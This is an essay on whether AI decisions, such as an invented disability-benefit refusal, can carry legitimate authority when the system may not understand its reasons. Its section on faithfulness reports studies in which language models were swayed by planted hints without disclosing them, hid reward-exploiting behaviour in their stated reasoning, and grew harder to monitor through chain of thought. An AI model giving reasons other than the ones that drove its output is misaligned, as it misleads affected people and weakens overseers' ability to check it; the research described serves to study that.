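# Can AI Outputs Carry Legitimate Authority If the System Does Not Understand Its Reasons?

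## What authority and legitimacy mean when a decision comes from an AI system

AI systems now take part in many of the decisions that public bodies and companies make about people. They score benefit claims, rank job applicants, draft judgments and official letters, and answer questions so fluently that many users treat the answers as final. These uses raise two older philosophical questions. Political philosophers ask what entitles one person or body to decide for others, and epistemologists, who study knowledge, ask when a listener may take somebody's word without checking it. AI also adds a difficulty of its own, because a system can produce a decision with a page of reasons for it, while philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it understands any of them.

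### A refused claim

In an invented case, Joan Pritchard has a damaged spine and applies to a government department for a disability benefit, which by law goes to anyone who cannot walk 50 metres on most days. She sends a form, a letter from her doctor and a report by her physiotherapist. A model trained on the department's past decisions scores each file from 0 to 100, and claims below 40 fail. Hers scores 31. A language model then writes the refusal letter. The only reason it gives is that the physiotherapist saw her walk 200 metres in the clinic. She has a month to appeal.

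British practice in 2025 stopped short of this, as far as outsiders could tell. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs most British benefits. According to an article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, the DWP has used a model trained on past fraud since about 2022 to score new claims for advance payments. Its staff review the claims that score above a threshold. Claimants have a right to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal.

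### Two kinds of authority

Pritchard's score is at most a reason to believe that she can walk 50 metres on most days, whereas the refusal settles that she gets no money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) similarly distinguishes a theoretical authority, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, who gives others reason to adopt a belief, from a practical authority, who gives them reason to act.

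A refusal is an odd sort of directive because it does not order Pritchard to do anything. Instead, it changes people's duties and entitlements. The payments clerk must now withhold the money, and Pritchard must appeal if she still wants it. Philosophers call the ability to make such changes a normative power. Promising is the everyday example, because a person who promises takes on a new duty. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes this power from the mere liberty to issue and enforce decisions, which could be justified even if nobody had a duty to comply. It also describes a fuller right to rule, which combines the liberty and the power with a claim to other people's compliance. For benefit decisions, the power matters most, because without it the department's refusal would only announce that the money was not coming.

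Most theorists also accept that practical authority gives "content-independent" reasons. The clerk who privately thinks the refusal is a mistake still has a reason to withhold payment, because the decision came from the right source in the right form. Joseph Raz, the legal philosopher whose theory of authority has been the most influential of recent decades, added that an authoritative decision "pre-empts" some of the reasons the clerk would otherwise weigh, replacing them rather than being weighed alongside them. An officer can weigh a score alongside the doctor's letter, which looks like a difference between the two kinds of authority. The difference may not be deep, since some philosophers hold that an expert's word can pre-empt a layperson's own reasons for belief in much the same way.

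### Legitimacy, and the belief in it

Legitimacy is the moral permissibility of exercising power over others. The department's power over Pritchard is legitimate only if the department actually meets the standards for exercising it. Social scientists often use the word to describe people's beliefs instead. The sociologist Max Weber, for example, treated a regime's legitimacy as a fact about what its participants believe (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Legitimacy*, 2010). Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, works in that tradition and defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among those subject to power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. Because such a belief can be mistaken, "perceived legitimacy" is a clearer name for it.

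Perceived legitimacy can be mistaken in both directions. Claimants may accept the department's letters because they are courteous and carry a familiar crest, even though the department never had the right to hand such claims to a machine. Or a newspaper campaign may turn the country against a system that meets every reasonable standard. Good performance doesn't guarantee that people will see a system as legitimate, either. Abiri gives the example of social media platforms, which let far more people publish but still faced a crisis over why a handful of firms should govern public speech. A survey in which most claimants say they trust the scoring model would measure perceived legitimacy, but it would be weak evidence, at best, about whether the department has the right to use the model.

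A legitimate decision can also be wrong. Suppose a properly appointed officer follows the proper procedure but misreads the physiotherapist's report and refuses Pritchard, who in fact meets the 50-metre test. The refusal is still the department's decision until someone with the power to overturn it does so. Now suppose an employee of the software company, who has no role in the benefits system, sends out refusals on the department's paper. The employee has no right to issue them, even if every refusal is correct.

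Fairness is a separate question, largely about how one claimant fares compared with another. Counsel reported that the DWP's own analyses of its advance-payments model had found statistically significant disparities by age, nationality, reported illness and couple status. A body can produce such disparities even when its right to decide claims is beyond dispute. Political philosophers disagree about how far fairness and legitimacy can be separated. John Rawls held that unjust institutions can be legitimate, but that just institutions always are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Pettit thinks a just social order can also lack legitimacy, if a state imposes it in an inappropriate way.

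### Adviser, drafter, decider

The case so far does not specify how the department's staff use the system's output, and their use of it affects where any authority could lie. Authority might belong to the output (a particular score or letter), the system that produced it, or the office that uses the system.

In the first case, the system is an adviser. An officer sees the score of 31, reads the file, makes up her own mind and writes the letter herself, so practical authority stays with her office. The score could have theoretical authority, but only as far as the model behind it deserves belief. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes two views of what that requires. On belief-based views, an epistemic authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate the reasons for its judgments, which rules out a scoring model without beliefs. On functionalist views, it is enough to be in a better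 position than others to supply reliable knowledge. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) instead ties legitimate epistemic authority to whether the people around the tool sufficiently understand what it does and cannot do. On that account, an officer who knows that the model handles fluctuating conditions badly would be better placed to rely on it than one who knows only its overall accuracy.

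People may defer to an AI system whether or not it has earned their deference. *How should AI knowledge be governed* (2026) describes students who let AI systems judge whether they have understood a subject, even though there is no process to certify, peer-review or appeal those judgments. The systems have de facto authority over these students, meaning that the students treat them as authorities.

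When the system acts as a drafter, it writes the refusal and an officer signs it. Formally, little has changed, because the signature still makes the decision, but much depends on how hard it is for the officer to withhold it. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, illustrate this with two firms. In one, an AI system recommends who should do which task, staff can question the recommendation, and a manager decides. In the other, the same recommendations take effect by default, and employees must justify any departure from them. The technology is identical, but it has much more influence in the second firm. A benefits department could cause the same shift with a one-line instruction that only officers who reject a draft must explain themselves in writing. Officers would formally keep their practical authority but exercise less and less of it.

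The last possibility is that the system decides and the letter goes out without any officer opening the file. Section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* provides for something like this in British law. It allows a benefit decision to be made by an officer or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Parliament thus accepted that a computer can make a decision, but required a person to be responsible for the computer's operation. The DWP has described its own practice more cautiously. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the British law-reform charity JUSTICE, the department stressed that automation only replaced rules-based processing steps and that the decisions remained those of the Secretary of State, the minister in charge.

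In arrangements like the one in Pritchard's case, practical authority belongs to the office, and the output gets its authority from the office, much as a red traffic light gets its authority from whoever regulates the road. If the department replaced its scoring model overnight with a competitor's, the next morning's refusals would be as binding as the previous day's. But if the software company ran the old model on Pritchard's file in its own building and printed the same letter word for word, that letter would not be binding. Yasseri and colleagues argue similarly, from sociology, that outputs can acquire authority through organisational rules even though the system does not hold authority as a human office-holder does.

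An office might not be able to lend its authority to just any method of deciding. A department could settle claims by tossing coins under the same statute, but few people would think Pritchard owed the results any respect. In *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, Cyr raises a related doubt about who or what may decide. Cyr suggests that for some decisions, it matters more that "a responsible moral agent" made them than that they are right, and that whether a decision is of this kind depends on how a community regards it.

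### Three kinds of reason

"Why did you refuse me?" has more than one true answer because "reason" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes reasons that favour an action, reasons for which someone acts, and reasons that merely explain what happened. For example, reducing child obesity might be an excellent reason for a finance minister to tax sugary drinks, but she might introduce the tax only because it helps her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

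Pritchard's file contains one of each. The physiotherapist's observation that she walked 200 metres is a normative reason for refusal. It counts in favour of refusal under the 50-metre rule, though not conclusively, and would do so even if everyone had ignored it. Suppose that an officer refuses the claim because the form mentions that Pritchard drives to work, which the officer takes as a sign that she gets about well. That is the operative reason, the consideration on which the officer based the decision. (Philosophers more often call it a motivating reason, but "operative" fits better where there may be no motive.) Her driving is a bad reason, since it reveals little about her walking. Finally, a page of the doctor's letter jammed in the scanner. The page held nothing new about her walking, but the model gives incomplete files lower scores, and the low score sent the claim to this officer.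 The jam helps to explain the refusal, but it is merely causal because no one treated it as a consideration in favour of refusing her.

Without the officer, the last two are hard to tell apart. Suppose the department's engineers rerun the file with one change at a time. Removing the mention of driving raises the score from 31 to 46, and restoring the page lost in the jam raises it to 42. Either change would have carried Pritchard past the threshold, and each works by altering an input to the same calculation. A human officer, by contrast, infers something from the driving and nothing from the jam. Whether the model bases its decision on the driving at all is open to dispute. On one influential view of human action, people act for a reason only if they take it to favour the act, and it is unclear what it would mean for a scoring model to do that.

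The engineers also delete the physiotherapist's report, and the score stays at 31. So the letter gives Pritchard a reason that is true and relevant but had no effect on the outcome. This is a failure of faithfulness, the degree to which the reasons a system states are the ones that produced its output. It happened here because one model computed the score and another wrote the letter.

### Four candidate conditions

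Whether the refusal has authority over Pritchard might depend on the system that produced it or on the people it affects. Under the understanding condition, an output has authority only if the system that produced it grasps the reasons for it. Under the accessibility condition, a decision is legitimate only if the people affected can obtain and assess the reasons for it. A thousand pages of model weights would not meet this condition, because Pritchard could obtain them but not assess them. The condition also needs to specify which kind of reason it requires. Her letter satisfies a version that requires a normative reason, but not one that requires the operative reason.

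Under the reliability condition, sufficiently accurate outputs need nothing further to have authority. This makes accuracy sufficient, whereas the understanding and accessibility conditions each name something necessary. A person can consistently hold both of those, but the reliability condition conflicts with the first if an accurate system does not understand its reasons, and with the second if nobody can explain them. Hardly anyone denies the much weaker claim that a decision-making system must be reasonably accurate. "Accurate" here has to mean agreement with the legal test applied to the full facts, because a model that has learned to match the department's past decisions may also have learned its past mistakes.

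A system can have any one of these three properties without the other two. A future system might understand the reasons for and against a claim as well as an experienced officer does, while its department keeps its reasoning confidential and gives it such poor files that it gets three claims in ten wrong. With a printed checklist of six questions and a published number of points for each, Pritchard can redo the sum herself and see where it goes wrong. But the checklist understands nothing, and it makes frequent errors because it has no question about good days and bad days. A vast statistical model might agree 99 times in 100 with a panel of specialists who have unlimited time for each file, although it has no understanding of disability and no one can follow how it reaches its results.

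Suppose a private insurer ran a system with all three virtues on applications for the state benefit, without being asked to. The system's decisions would be accurate and well explained, and it would understand them, but Pritchard could still ask who gave the insurer any say over her claim. The fourth candidate is therefore authorisation, a grant of the right to decide, made either by those subject to the decision or by a body entitled to act for them. Abiri warns against mistaking performance for authorisation, and Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue for the same distinction in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*. Like the other three, authorisation can exist without the rest, since a legislature could authorise a department to use an opaque model that is often wrong and does not understand its decisions.

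Some philosophers combine these candidates. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, rejects the idea that competence alone confers a right to exercise power, and requires authorisation and limits on how the powerful act. Lazar adds a "publicity requirement", related to the accessibility condition, that reasonably competent members of the political community must be able to determine that those in power are meeting these standards. The explanation is then owed to the whole community, not only to Pritchard. Lazar allows an exception when the moral stakes are high enough to override a lack of legitimacy or authority.

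The four candidates may not matter equally for both kinds of authority. A thermometer's reading can be worth believing without anyone authorising the thermometer, and an officer might reasonably say the same of a well-tested scoring model that only advises her. It does not follow that the model's accuracy would entitle it, or the department using it, to decide what Pritchard is owed.

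## What it would take for an AI system to understand its reasons

Whether an AI system understands its reasons depends partly on what understanding is, which philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls it "a protean concept", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* covers separate accounts based on mental representations, knowledge of causes, abilities and explanation. For AI systems, different accounts require different evidence. If understanding is a set of abilities, researchers can test for it from outside, but if it is an internal state, they have to look inside the system. If it is a conscious experience, it is unclear what they should look for.

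### Abilities, internal states and conscious grasp

The clinic walk in Joan Pritchard's letter supports refusal because somebody who can walk 200 metres can walk 50. The support is weak because the legal test concerns what she can do on most days, and the physiotherapist saw her on only one. If a colleague told an officer that the claim failed because of the clinic walk, the officer could know this without understanding why the walk supports refusal or why that support is weak.

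On the philosopher Alison Hills's 2016 account, this officer lacks the abilities of someone who understands why something is so. Such a person can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reason and, given the conclusion, supply the reason. She can also do both in similar but not identical cases. An officer with these abilities would see that the clinic walk counts for much more if the physiotherapist saw it at ten weekly appointments, and for very little if Pritchard had a painkilling injection that morning. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, notes that most recent work treats moral understanding as a kind of understanding why, so Hills's list can cover moral reasons as well as factual ones.

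Other philosophers locate understanding in the mental state behind these abilities. In *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that to understand something is to have a mental representation of it that one can manipulate in useful ways. A thought experiment by Ned Block shows why a system's internal workings might matter. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and replies to each remark by looking up the next line. Within that length, it would pass any conversational test of Hills's abilities. Yet it connects the clinic walk to the refusal only by storing one line after the other in a table. The table would be far too large to build, but many philosophers conclude from the example that two systems can give the same answers when only one understands them.

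Finally, some philosophers think that grasping a reason is at least partly a conscious experience. A student may be able to reproduce every step of a proof for weeks before she suddenly sees why it works. Similarly, an officer who has had a slipped disc may grasp, in a way that a healthy colleague doesn't, what it means to be unable to walk 50 metres, even if the two decide every file alike. But the experience is a poor guide to the abilities. People often feel that they have understood something and then get the first altered case wrong, and experienced officers handle hundreds of files correctly without that feeling.

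### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that computers do not understand is John Searle's, from 1980. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes back other characters, which are excellent answers. The people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. Searle argues that in the room he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

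According to the "systems reply", the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, and the man is only one component, like a computer's processor. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply deny that this follows, because the man would now be running a second system whose understanding of Chinese is not available to him. He would say no if someone asked him in English whether he understood Chinese, but following the rules would lead him to answer yes if someone asked in Chinese.

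The two sides rely on different accounts of understanding. Searle's evidence is what the man finds when he examines his own mind, which is decisive only if anyone who understands something would be aware of understanding it. The systems reply depends on understanding being a matter of what a system can do or how its parts are organised. By stipulation, the room has the abilities on Hills's list, at least in writing. Whether it has the right internal state depends on the rulebook, which Searle leaves vague. A rulebook of stock answers would make the room resemble Block's machine, but one that kept track of people, places and what follows from what would not. The thought experiment can therefore show which account a person holds, but it does little to show which account is correct.

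Searle also argued that a program handles symbols only by their shape, and that shape is not enough for meaning. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a more recent version of this argument, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recounts. In it, a very clever octopus listens in on the messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them, and then impersonates one of the two. The imitation fails when a good reply depends on circumstances the octopus cannot observe. As Freire and colleagues point out, the argument assumes that meaning is a relation between words and something outside language. On rival theories, a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, or in the inferences it supports. If one of these theories is right, a system that had only processed text could learn much of what "on most days" means in benefits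 law, because much of that meaning lies in what does and does not follow from the phrase.

### Testing whether reasons carry over

The abilities Hills describes suggest a simple test, which is to change the case and check whether the system still applies its reason correctly. Sceptics expect models to do badly. Freire and colleagues cite studies in which language models' reasoning was less robust than people's and transferred less well to new problems. Such results go out of date quickly, though, and a model's answer to a new problem shows little about what it took its reason to be in the old one.

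In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a model's explanations reflect how it decides. They gave a model a short description of, for example, a heart patient and had it produce a yes-or-no diagnosis and an explanation. They then picked a second patient from the same dataset who differed in at most two respects. A separate "predictor" model saw the first case and answer, and had to predict the original model's diagnosis of the second patient, once with the explanation and once without. If the explanation gives the model's actual criteria, it should make the prediction easier.

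Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they have gained nine of a possible 30 points, a score of 30%. A score of 0 means that the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means that it made the predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues ran 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predictors. The models scored between 11% and 36.5%. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

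Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and one should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who understood the stated principle would see that it still favored going straight on. We can't tell from the experiment whether the model failed to apply a principle it was really using or whether the principle had nothing to do with either choice.

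The test has other limits as a measure of understanding. It measures consistency rather than correctness, so a model that stated a foolish rule and always applied it would get full marks. The cases are also much simpler than Pritchard's file, since most are short lists of attributes such as age and blood pressure. Still, the scores would be hard to account for if the explanations were unrelated to how the models decide. A model's own explanations also helped the predictors more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some access to their own criteria that an outside observer lacks.

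### Looking inside the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal processes produce a model's output. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) combines their findings with philosophical accounts that treat understanding as seeing how things are connected. The paper distinguishes three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it links the many descriptions of one thing to a single internal representation. It understands the state of the world if it combines such representations into facts, and it has principled understanding if it has found a compact rule that unifies many facts.

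Their clearest example of a concept comes from a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into "features", patterns that tend to go with particular subjects. One feature became active when the Golden Gate Bridge came up, whether by name, by description, in another language or in a picture. The researchers checked whether it responded to bridges in general, and found that only the Golden Gate activated it most strongly. When they then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model's answer to a question about its physical form was that it was the bridge. This intervention matters because, as Freire and colleagues warn, being able to read information out of a model does not show that the model uses it.

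Grasping a reason requires linking one thing to another, which takes more than having a concept such as that of a bridge. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such links in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It could have recalled a familiar string of words, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The researchers used features to build a more readable copy of the model's workings, then traced how the features affected one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with California features, and its answer changed to "Sacramento". The intermediate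 step therefore helped produce the answer, although the researchers also found a shortcut leading directly from Dallas to Austin.

That mixture seems to be typical. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the same model contains both sophisticated and crude mechanisms, and that it is better to ask which mechanism handles a given task than whether the model as a whole understands. A benefits department would have to take this seriously, because the model that writes its letters might represent the link between a clinic walk and the 50-metre rule in one file and just complete a familiar phrase in the next. The published experiments mostly trace single facts and small sums, and it would be a big step from those to weighing a doctor's letter against a physiotherapist's report.

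Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel processes, one that estimated the sum and another that determined its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the standard school method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. That explanation gives a good reason to believe the answer is 95, but it does not describe how the model got there.

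### Whether the stated reasons are the operative ones

Understanding why a claim should fail is different from knowing why one refused it. An officer may understand the case against Pritchard well enough to explain it to anyone, but have refused her because of the remark about driving to work. The officer's understanding would then be idle, since it played no part in the decision. The understanding condition is much less interesting if idle understanding can satisfy it. It is more plausible if the reasons the system grasps must also be the ones that produced the output, which is why faithfulness matters.

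Most of the evidence concerns "chain of thought", the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the usual experiment to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

Chen and colleagues made the test more systematic in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions from two standard tests of academic knowledge, with and without a hint pointing to a particular option, such as a user's stated opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's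 reasoning did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was, on average, longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When the researchers rewarded models in training for exploiting hints, the models learned to exploit them but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Later experiments are more encouraging but harder to interpret. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. Young tested the six kinds of hint from Chen and colleagues' study on 12 models with public weights. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the developer and training method predicted them better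 than model size did. The rates also varied by type of hint, and models mentioned a user's opinion in only 53.9% of the cases where it had swayed them.

None of these percentages deserves much weight on its own. Young reports that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 answers produced overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way of training models to reason more faithfully, has since tightened the design by using only hints that point to wrong answers, on questions that the model gets right without them. The questions are open-ended, so a model is unlikely to land on the hinted answer by chance. Still, all of these studies find that models often leave out something that changed their answer.

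For someone in Pritchard's position, Young's most worrying finding is that the models acknowledged the hint far more often in their preliminary reasoning (about 87.5% of the time, by a rough keyword count) than in their final answers (about 28.6%). A claimant receives the final answer, so the department might send out a letter that omits the operative reason even though its own file plainly shows it.

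Real benefit claims don't contain planted hints, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions too. One sign is a model that gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and justifies it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. Another sign is reasoning that continues long after the model has settled on an answer, which Boppana and colleagues observed in research described in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). The same review cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, much as a person who needs paper to multiply two long numbers can hardly fake the working.

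Models seem to need written reasoning less and less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that models that predict text better after their initial training also solve problems better without writing anything out, and that some changes to their architecture have the same effect. Later training can also make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. OpenAI describes its measures of both abilities as imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In December, draganover's post on the forum LessWrong, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), compiled further evidence for the link between text prediction and silent problem-solving. The same month, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and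 colleagues, 2026) reported from the UK AI Security Institute's own tests that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Some researchers think faithfulness is the wrong goal, which is a sensible position for a company that wants to catch dangerous behaviour but doesn't help a claimant much. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain that OpenAI cares about faithfulness only as far as it helps a monitor predict what a model will do. They add that it is "operationally hard or impossible to measure". If a model multiplies two long numbers without writing down that two times two is four, the missing step won't mislead anyone who checks the working. But Pritchard wants to know what counted against her, not what the system will do next, and an omitted remark about driving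 could mislead her about that.

### People misreport their reasons too

If understanding required faithful self-report, human officers might lack it too. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. None mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and almost all denied that it could have had an effect when the experimenters asked. This closely resembles a hint experiment, with the position of the stockings as the hint.

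In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most of the swaps went unnoticed. When asked to explain their choice, people gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected, and some pointed to details that only that face had.

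Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their own behaviour, they often rely on common-sense theories of what usually influences people. Their evidence was that outsiders given only a description of the situation tended to guess the same reasons as the participants gave. Mayne and colleagues' results are rather favourable to the models by comparison, because the models' own explanations were more informative than an outsider's. But the tasks are so different that these experiments are a poor basis for ranking people and models by honesty or self-knowledge.

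An officer often can't give her real reasons for a decision, and nobody concludes that she doesn't understand disability, so a model's inability to give its real reasons doesn't by itself show that it lacks understanding. In one respect, the model is easier to investigate. Engineers can rerun Pritchard's file without the remark about driving, whereas an officer who has read the remark can't assess the file as if she hadn't. But a hidden bias in the model could affect many more claims, because a department may use the same model for every claim in the country, while an officer's bias affects only the files on her own desk.

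### How far current systems understand

The scoring model in Pritchard's case has almost none of Hills's abilities. It can produce a new score for an altered file, but it can't follow or give an explanation, or tell a good reason for a 31 from a bad one. The language model that wrote the letter belongs to a type of system that has all of these abilities to some degree. Such models can explain, follow explanations and extend them to new cases, and for simple questions there is good evidence that internal links between ideas help to produce the answers. But they are inconsistent. A model may state a principle in one case and fail to apply it in a slightly different one, and the reasons in its final answer may leave out the deciding factor. These failings are a matter of degree, and better training may reduce them, but the trend towards models solving problems without writing out their steps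 undermines any method that relies on reading what a model writes.

If understanding has to be conscious, none of this evidence is relevant. We have no generally accepted theory of consciousness from which to derive a test. A model's own reports of understanding don't help, because it learned from text in which people often describe their experiences. Experts mostly doubt that present systems are conscious and are unsure about later ones. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey, conducted before today's language models arrived, in which about 82% of professional philosophers rejected, or leaned against, the view that current AI systems were conscious, and about 3% accepted or leaned towards it. In a later survey, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024 at 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100.

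A department that wanted to meet the understanding condition would therefore need to know which account of understanding the condition assumes. The department could write 50 altered versions of Pritchard's file, with the injection in one and the ten appointments in another, and check whether the language model's conclusions and reasons changed as they should. But the department has no comparable way to find out whether the model is conscious of anything when it writes that she can walk.

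## The argument that a decision needs a decider who acts for reasons

Some philosophers think a department's models would lack something else that a decider needs, whatever the models understand. The legal philosopher Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues this most directly in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024). Critics of AI judges usually complain that these systems make mistakes or lack empathy, and better technology might fix both. Ebrahimi Afrouzi wants an objection that would hold even if an AI judge's rulings matched a good human judge's word for word. He writes about courts but extends the objection to other decisions that someone has to justify, such as refusing a loan, so it would presumably cover Joan Pritchard's refusal too.

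### The Martian and the syntax monster

The argument has three premises:

1. In any legal system worth having, a valid judicial decision rests on a rationale that answers a normative question, such as why one person ought to pay another.
2. The outputs of AI systems rest on correlations.
3. Correlations do not answer normative questions.

If all three are true, AI systems cannot give valid decisions in any such legal system.

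The thought experiment behind the argument builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that the same behaviour can be predicted in several ways. Dennett imagined Martians who know physics so well that they can predict Wall Street's closing figures days ahead, although they see only swarms of particles where we see brokers and bids. Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines one of these Martians as a judge in a universe where physics determines everything that happens. The Martian calculates what a human judge's printer would have printed and issues that as the ruling. A second creature, the syntax monster, lives in a universe where the patterns in existing texts determine every later text. It reads the parties' documents, works out the string of characters a human judge would have written, and issues that as its ruling.

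Both creatures always reach the same ruling as the human judge. Suppose each rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can only reply that, given how the particles were arranged, a human court would have printed those words. The monster can only reply that certain strings of characters regularly appear together. Neither has told Tom why he ought to pay, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably laugh and keep his money. Tom could do the same if a human judge's only explanation for the ruling was that she had missed lunch.

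For Ebrahimi Afrouzi, a rationale can be unconvincing, or appeal to a pointless or corrupt rule, as long as it is an attempt to justify the outcome. "There is a rule that says so" is enough, and according to a footnote, even a tyrant's whim would be.

He contrasts the judge with two people whom the monster could replace. One is an economist who issues daily market forecasts. Her own forecasts rest on correlations, so nothing is missing from the monster's. The other is Anna, a literary critic, whose editor prints the monster's prediction of her review instead of waiting for her to write it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks nothing is missing here either, because the rationale behind a review doesn't matter. The critic is a less convincing example. A review is a judgment of whether a novel is good, and many readers would feel cheated to learn that nobody had read the novel. They might put up with the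 substitution because a bad review doesn't deprive them of anything they were entitled to. In that case, the judge and the critic differ in the judge's power over Tom, not just in the kind of question they answer.

### Whether correlations leave room for reasons

The third premise looks sound, with a small qualification. A correlation can become a legal reason when the law makes it one, as when a court considers a defendant's record because people with long records reoffend more often. Otherwise, a correlation doesn't establish what anyone ought to do.

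The second premise is the weak one, because a decision can "rest on" both an operative reason and the physical or mathematical process that produced it. The firing of an officer's neurons produced her refusal of the claim, and the Martian could predict every word of her letter from physics, but her operative reason may still be the clinic walk. A complete statistical description of a language model might likewise be compatible with a true description in terms of reasons.

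Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that this comparison confuses two levels. Neurons correspond to the electrical activity in a computer's circuits. That activity gives rise to the statistical process, just as the activity of neurons gives rise to normative reasoning. He also cites a widespread consensus that reasoning cannot be reduced to brain activity, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to electronics.

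This reply helps him less than it seems to. Even if the statistics sit one level above the circuits, the model could represent and apply the 50-metre rule at a level above the statistics. The contrast about reduction is also doubtful. One of the best-known arguments against reducing minds to brains is that very different physical systems could have the same thought, but very different hardware can also run the same algorithm.

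The thought experiment cannot settle the matter, because Ebrahimi Afrouzi stipulates how the monster decides. For real systems, he relies on the general claim that AI only predicts. His example is a system that flags hate speech by predicting which posts a human moderator would flag. In 2023, Balagopalan and colleagues found that such a system does better when trained on people's judgments of whether posts break the rule than on their judgments of whether posts contain what the rule forbids, because people are more lenient when they judge violations. For Ebrahimi Afrouzi, better data makes the predictions more accurate, but the system still only predicts what moderators would flag.

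That description fits the scoring model in Pritchard's case fairly well. The department trained it on past decisions, so her score of 31 is roughly an estimate of how officers would have treated her file. An officer who considered only what other officers would do, and never looked at the rule, would have the same defect.

It fits a language model less well if the model has the rule and the file in front of it. Such a model first learned by predicting text, but how a system learned doesn't establish how it now handles a case. People also learn rules partly by copying others. In the experiment with the capital of Texas, researchers swapped one internal representation for another and the model's answer changed to match. Suppose engineers found a model's representation of the 50-metre limit and changed it to 500 metres, and the model then made the award instead of refusing it. It would be hard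 to argue that the rule had played no part in the refusal, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts even mechanical rule-following as a rationale. The experiment could also fail to give this result, and results could differ between files. He says that an AI judge with a normative rationale would be a fictional machine, unlike the technology he is discussing. But this risks making the second premise true by definition, and it doesn't establish which kind of machine the department has bought.

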